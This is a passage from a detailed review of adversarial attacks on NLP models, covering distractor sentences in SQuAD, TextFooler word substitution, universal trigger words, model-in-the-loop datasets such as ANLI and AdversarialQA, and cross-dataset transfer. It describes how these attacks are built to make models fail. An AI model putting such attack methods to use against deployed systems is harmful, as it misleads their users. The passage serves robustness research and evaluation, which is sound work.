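AddSent needs the model's answers for up to five versions of the inserted sentence. The AddOneSent variant adds one approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny needs the most access because it uses the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. It produces gibberish by starting with ten random common words and repeatedly replacing them with other common words or words from the question, choosing whichever most lowers the expected F1.

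Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. Average F1 on the four systems they also tested with AddAny fell to 6.7. All sixteen predate BERT, and one was the logistic regression model from the original SQuAD paper, so these scores are not evidence about fine-tuned transformers.

Crowd workers scored an F1 of 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates how often people were fooled because it keeps the worst result from up to five groups of workers, and one group might well make a mistake even if all five saw the same passage. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% of the errors of the four main systems. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison. Under it, people lost 3.4 points and the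 systems lost 28.8.

AddAny's gibberish mostly exploited quirks of the network it was tuned against. Sequences tuned against BiDAF lowered its F1 to 4.8, but another network, Match-LSTM, still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen to fool BiDAF lowered Match-LSTM's F1 to 32.7, close to the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM itself. This suggests that both networks tend to favor sentences that match the question.

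### Fine-tuned transformers on similar distractors

Pre-training did not remove the weakness. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) fine-tuned ELECTRA-small on SQuAD 1.1. Adding one sentence to each passage lowered the model's F1 from 83.9 to 29.2. That is lower than the average of the 2017 systems, but Marcus used new distractors written by GPT-3.5, a large language model, and does not describe any human check that the original answers were still correct.

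Some distractor sentences arguably did answer the question. For the question of what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, the right answer is "stronger", but the distractor is a sentence comparing the same committees to elephants in the African savannah. That comparison is absurd, but it does answer the question. In 29 of 100 errors that Marcus examined, the distractor had kept some of the question's nouns.

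*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) tested ELECTRA-small on Jia and Liang's original AddOneSent data, and its F1 fell only from 86 to 71.0. This average understates the damage, because the paper identified just 728 of the 1,787 items as distracting. On those 728, exact match was 45.3%, compared with 78% on ordinary SQuAD. Marcus's model scored 24.0% exact match under attack, so the choice of distractors probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

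Stronger encoders lose less accuracy when misleading sentences are inserted into a passage. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested models on RACE, a multiple-choice dataset, after inserting two altered statements at random places in each passage, each supporting a wrong option. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, about chance level for four options. RoBERTa-large fell from 83.7% to 62.3%, and ALBERT from 86.0% to 69.2%. Annotators judged 98% of a sample of 50 altered items to be valid and answered 89.8% correctly.

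### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang added distractors to BiDAF's training data, and its F1 under AddSent doubled from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test by moving the distractor to the front of the passage and using different fake answers. F1 fell to 39.2, only slightly higher than the 34.3 scored by a BiDAF trained without distractors.

*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) explains why this training failed. The distractor is always the last sentence of an altered training passage, so that sentence never contains the right answer. The fake answers also repeat. For example, the fake answer is Chicago whenever the right answer is a city. A network can therefore lower its training loss by ignoring last sentences and rejecting a few names, without checking whether a sentence answers the question.

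To remove these cues, Wang and Bansal put each distractor at a random place in the passage and drew its fake answer from real SQuAD answers of the same type. They tested a version of BiDAF that used ELMo's pre-trained vectors and was trained on data in which 20% of the examples had distractors. The table gives its F1.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random place | First, with new fake answers |
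|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The distractor's position was a stronger cue than the fixed set of fake answers. In a separate comparison, a model trained with randomly placed distractors but a fixed list of fake answers scored 73.7 on the last test, only 3.4 points lower than one trained with varied fake answers.

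Training on varied distractors closed most of the gap with ordinary passages and lowered the SQuAD score by only about one point. But the same procedure altered the questions in all four attacked test sets, so the network may have learned to recognise its output. Si and colleagues concluded that training on attacked examples is not a reliable defence, because their models largely learned artifacts of the attacks. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they inoculated BiDAF with distractors.

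Marcus varied the number of distractors instead. After training with one distractor at the end of each passage, ELECTRA-small's F1 was 84.2 on such passages, but 34.4 with two distractors and 24.1 with one at the front. Training with four or five distractors raised F1 above 70 in every arrangement except a single distractor at the front, where it stayed below 40. Marcus could not explain this exception, but it suggests that these models, too, had learned something about where distractors usually appear.

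### Training on unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have a plausible wrong answer in the passage, so training on them might teach a model to reject distractors it has never seen. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* by fine-tuning three encoders on SQuAD 1.1 or 2.0. One was SpanBERT, a BERT variant pre-trained to predict runs of masked words. The researchers then attacked answerable questions with sentences similar to AddOneSent's. The table gives F1 before and after the attack. For the last column, they did not let the model answer "unanswerable".

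| Model | Trained on 1.1 | Trained on 2.0 | Trained on 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 made more errors than those trained on SQuAD 1.1, but many of the additional errors were predictions that the question was unanswerable. Under attack, the RoBERTa trained on 2.0 switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions and to a wrong span on 8.0%, while the one trained on 1.1 switched to a wrong span on 24.5%. When the models had to answer, those trained on 2.0 outperformed those trained on 1.1 by 4.6 to 7.2 points. Their average F1 under attack on five other datasets was also higher, at 42.3 compared with 39.3.

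Forcing the model to answer gives it information it would not have in practice, namely that every question has an answer. Even when the model can refuse, a refusal may do less harm than a wrong answer, but F1 does not distinguish between them.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 also introduced a weakness. Tran and colleagues added sentences that repeat most of the question but put "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice is typically left "independent", the added sentence describes a choice as "not independent". BERT's F1 fell from 84.8 to 24.2, RoBERTa's from 78.1 to 21.0 and SpanBERT's from 87.3 to 28.6, mostly because the models changed their predictions to "unanswerable".

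The researchers think the models find the sentence most like the question and rely on it, instead of the whole passage, to predict whether the question has an answer. SQuAD 2.0 may encourage this, since its writers often made questions unanswerable by using a negation or an antonym.

### Replacing words with near-synonyms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that searches for word replacements that change a model's prediction. It ranks the words by how much the model's scores change when each one is deleted, then works through them from the most influential down. For each word, it takes up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech and discards those that make the sentence too different from the original, according to a computed similarity score. If no replacement changes the predicted label, it keeps the one that most lowers the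 model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

In one SNLI example, the program changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", which changed BERT's label. On 1,000 examples from each dataset, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI and from 85.1% to 9.6% on matched MNLI. ESIM's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 5.1% on SNLI and from 77.6% to 7.7% on matched MNLI, so pre-training gave almost no protection. On SNLI, where the attacked texts average eight words, the program usually had to replace only one or two words.

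These figures describe the worst case a search can find for a particular model. ESIM correctly labelled 54.6% of the altered examples that BERT mislabelled. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 59.2%. That is still a drop of 30 points, which is a large loss if the replacements preserve the meaning.

### Fixed trigger words

An attacker can also put the same word in front of every hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for these trigger words by calculating how changing a word's vector would affect the loss of two networks, one of them ESIM. The best triggers lowered accuracy to nearly zero on SNLI's entailed and neutral pairs, but reduced it by only about 10–20% on contradictions. With "nobody" in front of each hypothesis, one network labelled 99.43% of entailed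 pairs as contradictions.

The triggers also fooled a third network, which the search had not used. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the networks exploit biases in the dataset. This fits the earlier finding that "nobody" occurs almost only in SNLI's contradictions. None of the three networks was a fine-tuned transformer.

"Nobody" is a questionable test word because adding it to the start of a hypothesis may make the hypothesis ungrammatical or truly contradictory to the premise. Other triggers avoid this problem. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports that "mars" lowered an SNLI classifier's accuracy on one group of pairs from 91% to 0.1%. The randomly chosen word "sisters" lowered it to 0.6%, so searching carefully for a trigger was hardly necessary.

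### Whether the altered examples keep their answers

An attack reveals a model's error only if the original answer is still right. AddSent usually meets this condition. Jia and Liang checked 100 AddSent passages that fooled BiDAF and found one in which the added sentence could count as an answer, along with seven minor grammatical errors.

Replacing words is riskier, especially in NLI, where a small change in meaning can change the label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a kid in a red hat entails "A kid is running", but if "kid" becomes "girl" in that sentence, the right label is neutral. In another example, the program replaced "shows" with "testify", which has the wrong sense and is ungrammatical.

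To measure the problem, they asked people to judge original and altered versions of 100 SNLI examples. Grammar ratings averaged 4.50 out of 5 for the originals and 4.27 for the altered versions, and the labels agreed for 85% of the pairs. If the other 15% had all changed their correct label and BERT had labelled every one of them correctly, its accuracy under attack would be about 17% instead of 4%. The true correction is probably smaller, since people also disagree about unaltered SNLI examples. Even with the full correction, TextFooler would fool BERT on most examples.

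Cruder word replacement damages the text more. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced a quarter of the words in SQuAD passages with their nearest neighbours in a word-vector space. In one passage, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". People judged that passages kept their meaning in only 65% of cases and noted that many sentences were ungrammatical.

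Automatic paraphrases kept the meaning in 83% of cases and caused no large increase in errors. When the paraphrasing program had to avoid the five words that most affected the model's prediction, BERT's F1 on 1,000 questions fell only from 90.0 to 84.6. BERT was therefore fairly robust to rewording on this task.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of attacked examples from several GLUE tasks, found a similar problem with validity. Annotators often disagreed about the labels of the unfiltered examples. According to the paper, many adversarial sentences have unreliable labels, which makes models look less robust than they are.

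### Old failures and newer models

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers often cite old failures as if they applied to current models. One of his main examples is Jia and Liang's result. A prominent 2020 paper cites it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although the systems Jia and Liang tested predate BERT. In a sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pre-trained models, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

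Bowman believes such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave society less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. He recommends that researchers who report a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

In 2021, the newest model for which Bowman could cite results was XLNet, from 2019. The table adds later scores on Jia and Liang's attacks. All scores are F1 scores, and the ordinary scores for the last two models come from the original RoBERTa and DeBERTa papers.

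| System | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, several models combined (2017) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BERT-base | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.6 | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| DeBERTa-large | 95.5 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports the RoBERTa scores under attack. It labels the higher figure in each pair as exact match, although exact match can't exceed F1. The attacked scores for DeBERTa come from *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). F1 under AddSent rose from 39.4 for ReasoNet to 86.5 for DeBERTa, and DeBERTa matches human performance on AddOneSent.

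The match may be partly due to how the scores were averaged. Fewer than half the items in the AddOneSent file that Chen and Tanrikulu used contained a distracting sentence. If DeBERTa's 89.1 is an average over the same file, and its F1 on the items without a distracting sentence was 95.5, its F1 on the rest would be about 80. That loss of roughly 16 points would still be much smaller than the 2017 systems' losses.

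Bowman is therefore right that the 2017 figures provide little information about later encoders, but newer attacks still lower these encoders' scores. RoBERTa lost 21 points in Tran and colleagues' 2023 experiment. DeBERTa-large scored 58.4% on *Adversarial GLUE*'s matched MNLI examples, compared with 91.1% on ordinary MNLI.

Prompted models can have the same weakness. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested large language models on questions that require combining several facts. Adding four paragraphs that seem to support a wrong answer lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so by Bowman's standard this result should not be cited as a failure of current models either.

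## Questions and hypotheses written by people to fool a model

Programs such as AddSent and TextFooler each alter text in one fixed way, so a model can learn to recognise their output without getting better at the task. People who write their own questions or hypotheses can try any weakness they can think of. In adversarial data collection, also called collection with a model in the loop, writers see the model's answer to each attempt and keep trying until it makes a mistake. ANLI, for inference, and AdversarialQA, for reading comprehension, were built this way.

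### How writers built ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues describe ANLI in *Adversarial NLI*. They collected it in three rounds, each with the same steps.

1. A crowd worker sees a premise of several sentences and a target label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives each label. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds.
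3. If the model chooses another label, two other workers label the pair. If they disagree, a third decides. The pair counts as a verified error if these workers confirm the writer's label.
4. The researchers add the new pairs to the training data, train a stronger model and start the next round against it.

One premise from the second round defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. Two of the three checkers chose contradiction and one chose neutral, so the pair stayed in the data.

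The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training data also include hypotheses that the model labelled correctly.

| Round | Model to fool | Premises from | Training pairs | Test pairs | Model wrong, % | Wrong and verified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7 | 18.3 |
| 2 | RoBERTa-large | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
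| 3 | RoBERTa-large | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5 | 8.6 |

The BERT model had been trained on SNLI and MNLI. The RoBERTa models had also been trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI, and on all earlier rounds. In the last two rounds, each attempt went to one of several RoBERTa copies chosen at random, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

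The share of hypotheses that caused verified model errors fell by more than half after the first round. Counting only Wikipedia premises, it fell again in the third round, to 6.9%. RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT and also had more training data, so the first drop does not show how much the adversarial examples helped.

In the last two rounds, about half of the apparent model errors failed verification. If a writer's hypothesis does not fit the target label, a model that answers correctly appears to be wrong. Searching for model errors therefore also turns up writers' errors, so adversarial datasets need more checking than ordinary ones.

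### BERT and RoBERTa at release

The table shows accuracy on the ANLI test sets and on MNLI's matched development set.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT, with FEVER and ANLI added | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, with FEVER and ANLI added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
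| XLNet, with FEVER and ANLI added | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 by construction, because that test set consists entirely of pairs this BERT got wrong. RoBERTa's 47.6% is more informative, because no writer had tried to fool RoBERTa in that round. Its score was 43 points lower than on MNLI, so RoBERTa shared many of BERT's weaknesses. Training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's round 1 score by 26 points without harming its MNLI score, but the model still got fewer than half of the pairs from later rounds right.

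Some of the improvement came from learning the writers' habits. Part of the test set was written by workers who contributed nothing to the training data. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI did about equally well on these workers' pairs (31.4%) and on the whole test set (31.1%). After training on ANLI, it scored 49.7% on their pairs and 53.7% on the whole set. This four-point gap appeared only after training on other workers' writing, which suggests an annotation artifact, although Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. BERT's gap was five points.

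ANLI also contains some kinds of examples that MNLI lacks. An expert who examined 500 development pairs from each round found that 38% of those in round 1 involved numbers or quantities. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on Naik and colleagues' number test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the negation and word overlap tests.

### Questions written to beat three reading models

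In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of the reading comprehension model that writers faced. A writer read a Wikipedia passage, asked a question and highlighted the answer. The model won if its answer had an F1 above 40% against the writer's. For example, "New York City" has an F1 of 80% against "New York", so the extra word would not count as a mistake. The writer kept asking questions until the model lost.

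The researchers ran this procedure separately against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD 1.1. Writers beat the three models 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time, respectively. Each model's set has 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. Together the three sets make up AdversarialQA. Writers who faced stronger models reused less of the passage's wording. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD but 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa.

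The table gives RoBERTa-large's F1 after training on different data. The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because only one reference answer counts for each question.

| Training data | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, all 87,599 questions | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD, 10,000 questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
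| Written against BiDAF, 10,000 | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT, 10,000 | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa, 10,000 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The F1 of RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD fell from 64.3 on questions written to fool BiDAF to 26.7 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. The human score fell by only about five points.

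Writers also found weaknesses specific to one copy of a model. The RoBERTa copy used during collection had an F1 of 5.9 on the questions that fooled it, while copies retrained on the same data with other random seeds averaged 26.7. Bartolo and colleagues therefore suggest using several copies during collection, as in ANLI's later rounds.

Questions written to fool a weak model also helped train a stronger one. Training RoBERTa on the BiDAF set instead of an equal number of SQuAD questions raised its F1 on the RoBERTa set from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. It lowered the score on SQuAD by only 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 for the RoBERTa set. Training on the adversarial sets combined with all of SQuAD avoided this drop.

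After training on 10,000 questions written to fool it, BiDAF scored an F1 of 11.6 on test questions from the same set, lower than the 15.7 it scored after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. By the logic of inoculation, this suggests that the network itself was limited, whereas BERT and RoBERTa failed partly because their training data lacked suitable examples.

### Whether tests built from a model's errors are fair

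Nie and colleagues defend adversarial collection as a way to keep tests difficult. Models reached human scores on GLUE soon after BERT appeared, and researchers learn little from a fixed test once that happens. With a model in the loop, researchers can collect a new round of examples whenever models catch up. Other people also confirm the right answers, so the failures are real model errors.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that standard tests are saturated and flawed, but they disagree that the solution is to select examples that current models get wrong. This can leave out any skill that the model used to select the examples has mastered, so a new model could lack that skill without losing points. It can also reward a model for making different errors rather than fewer.

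A made-up case shows how the second problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary examples correctly and model B answers 880, including 40 of the 100 that A gets wrong. On a test made only of those 100 examples, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although A is more accurate on the full set.

ANLI's results show a milder version of this. With both models trained on all three rounds, RoBERTa beats XLNet on MNLI and round 1, but XLNet beats RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa. AdversarialQA has a similar reversal. After training on SQuAD and all three AdversarialQA sets, RoBERTa beats BERT by 2.9 points on questions written to fool BERT, while BERT beats RoBERTa by 1.5 points on questions written to fool RoBERTa.

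*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of encoders fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, most scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models scored higher, and RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. These rounds were therefore hard for nearly every model of the time, but they made RoBERTa look weaker than it was compared with the others.

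The same researchers studied the problem on a larger scale by filtering examples automatically instead of having people write them. Their program, a version of AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on an adversary model's vectors and removes the test examples that these classifiers usually get right. They applied it to MNLI and three other datasets with 18 different adversaries. Most of the models had scored 80–90% on MNLI, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking changed from one adversary to another, and nearly every model dropped several places when it was used as the adversary.

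Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed, so a ranking on such a test depends heavily on doubtful labels. But these findings are about filtering existing examples, not asking people to write new ones. Phang and colleagues say there are too few datasets built with different adversaries to show whether rankings are equally unstable when people write the examples.

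Bowman and Dahl give good reason to be wary of model rankings on these sets, especially the ranks of the adversary (the model the writers tried to fool) and closely related models. Their objection is weaker against the claim that the sets expose real gaps, since models that no writer had targeted also did poorly. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and never judging a set's difficulty by its adversary's score.

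Bowman and Dahl would rather have ordinary test sets with better design, more careful labels and either harder examples or far more of them. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They would still allow occasional adversarial competitions alongside these test sets.

### Adversarial and ordinary training data at equal size

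Adversarial pairs can be useful for training even if they make an unfair test. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with the same number of ANLI pairs. Accuracy on the development set of ANLI's first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 89.8% to 90.3%, and on SNLI it fell from 92.5% to 92.3%. The MNLI and SNLI changes are small enough to occur between two training runs of the same model, so the experiment shows a benefit on adversarial pairs but not on ordinary ones. ANLI also has longer premises than the data it replaced, so the gain may not come only from the way people wrote the hypotheses.

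Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that difference by giving workers the same pool of Wikipedia passages and randomly assigning each worker to write questions against BERT-large, against ELECTRA-large or with no model. From the BERT and no-model groups, they built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with equal numbers for every passage. The first contained only questions that fooled BERT, the second a random sample of all the questions written against BERT, and the third questions written with no model. The table gives RoBERTa-large's F1 after training on each set.

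| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions by the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Natural Questions | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |

Fine-tuning on adversarial questions helped on AdversarialQA and DROP, which were also collected with a model in the loop, but usually hurt performance on other datasets. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT-large instead, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 other datasets.

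Much of the harm comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. On SQuAD, RoBERTa lost 4.6 points with the questions that fooled BERT but only 0.8 with the random selection. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model brought no clear gain on AdversarialQA either. Wrong answers may be part of the reason. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with the wrong span highlighted would tend to count as fooling the model. The kinds of questions may matter too, since writers asked fewer "who" and "when" questions when they faced BERT, which probably answered those well.

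One round of adversarial collection may be too few to judge the method. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on just ten paragraphs to see what happens when writers have tried most kinds of example. One group of workers wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa-large, and a third wrote against one that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers checked them all. For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 hypotheses on the same paragraphs without a model.

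Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but those results then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model scored about 79%. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The adversarial hypotheses were more varied than the ordinary ones and contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on the adversarial hypotheses and 75.4% on the ordinary ones.

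Some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained another encoder, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the adversarial hypotheses and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, so the adversarial hypotheses reduced errors by 16%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much to collect, but the researchers still consider them better value for a large dataset, because adding more ordinary examples eventually stops helping.

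The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs used in training. On HANS and MNLI's mismatched set, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from. So neither study found that adversarial training data make a model generally more robust on text from other sources.

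### Newer scores and doubtful labels

Researchers still use ANLI. For example, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses its third round to study learning from examples in a prompt. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and got 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. These scores are slightly lower than RoBERTa's at ANLI's release on round 1 and 8 to 11 points higher on the other two. Without fine-tuning, the model performed at chance.

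That comparison depends on which RoBERTa results are used as the baseline. Boufouss and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa-large, which reached 58.0%, 35.9% and 35.7%, far below the published scores. Their RoBERTa and text-based Qwen results come from single runs.

Prompted models had trouble with ANLI for years. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. None exceeded 70% on round 3, even with several examples in the prompt, although the best models reached 80–90% on some other NLI datasets. The models had no instruction training, which may have lowered their scores.

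In their November 2026 study of deleted words, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also report scores on intact pairs. The averages over the three rounds were 57.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 63.6% for Mistral Large 3, 71.4% for GPT-4o and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering. The small Qwen model, fine-tuned on the task, averaged 61%, so it did about as well as some much larger models that answer directly.

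Bad labels probably explain only a small part of the remaining errors. The expert who examined ANLI's development pairs marked 3–4% in each round as ambiguous or debatable, while Grok 4.7 got 22% wrong. But one person's marks may understate how often readers would disagree. Madaan and colleagues found some room for interpretation in all 40 of the Llama errors they examined on MNLI, but they did not do the same check on ANLI.

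More of the answers in AdversarialQA are doubtful. For 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those against BERT and 17% of those against RoBERTa, none of three other workers matched the writer's answer. Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions from the development and test sets, though they acknowledged that some were probably valid. They did not run this check on the training questions.

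After training on all the data, BERT had the best F1 on the questions that remained in the RoBERTa set, at 54.2. People scored 73.7. In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues reported a highest F1 of 36.4 on that set's development questions, with less training data. Both results are too old to indicate how current models would do.

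## Tests on text from new sources and later edits

Researchers test fine-tuned models on datasets from other projects, passages from other sources and later versions of the original passages. These tests are meant to measure how often a model would fail on text that was not chosen to make it fail, which adversarial examples do not show.

### Transfer between question-answering datasets

Yogatama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ELMo models on SQuAD 1.1 and tested them on four other datasets without further training. TriviaQA pairs questions written by trivia enthusiasts with web pages found afterwards. QuAC consists of dialogues in which a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL contains questions about the roles of participants in a single sentence, and QA-ZRE contains factual questions about people and things. The table shows F1 scores, and its last column is for a BERT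 trained jointly on all five datasets, MNLI and SNLI.

| Test dataset | ELMo, trained on SQuAD | BERT, trained on SQuAD | BERT, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 32.9 | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 45.0 | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 68.7 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 60.2 | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a dataset rather than a task. But the drop from SQuAD's 86.5 is a poor measure of transfer, because some datasets are harder than others. A better measure compares two models on the same test set:

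transfer loss = score of a model trained on the target dataset − score of a model trained elsewhere.

The loss relative to the jointly trained BERT is 37 points on TriviaQA and 33 on QA-ZRE, but only 4 on QuAC and 7.5 on QA-SRL. Most of the 30-point gap between SQuAD and QuAC therefore comes from QuAC's difficulty.

Datasets also differ in what counts as an answer. Sen and Saffari found that answers average 3 words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC. If a model marks the 3 most important words of a 14-word answer, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/14, so its F1 is 0.35. On TriviaQA, the SQuAD-trained BERT scored 13.4 on exact match and 35.6 on F1, which suggests that it often found part of the answer but put the boundaries in the wrong place.

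Sen and Saffari also tested each of their five fine-tuned BERT models on all five datasets. On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset scored highest. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 48.7 on Natural Questions and 41.1 on NewsQA, compared with 73.5 and 60.1 for the models trained on those datasets. The models trained on the other four datasets scored between 39.4 and 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0. Sen and Saffari took the higher of these scores as a sign that SQuAD is relatively easy, but a program that marks every question as unanswerable would score about 50.

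Shortcuts can also carry over to new datasets, so a good score on new data does not prove that a model has stopped relying on word overlap. More of the five models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with its passage, but if the question had no answer, greater overlap meant that fewer of them identified it as unanswerable.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, tried to separate the effects of passages, questions and types of reasoning. They trained BERT-base on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets. One comparison uses two versions of TriviaQA, one that pairs trivia questions with web search snippets and one that pairs them with Wikipedia pages. SearchQA has trivia questions and web snippets, while SQuAD has Wikipedia passages and questions written by crowd workers. The table gives exact match scores, with each score as a share of the TriviaQA-trained model's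 score in brackets.

| Trained on | TriviaQA with web snippets | TriviaQA with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 53.2 (88%) | 35.4 (71%) |
| SQuAD | 37.8 (62%) | 33.4 (67%) |
| The same version of TriviaQA | 60.7 | 50.1 |

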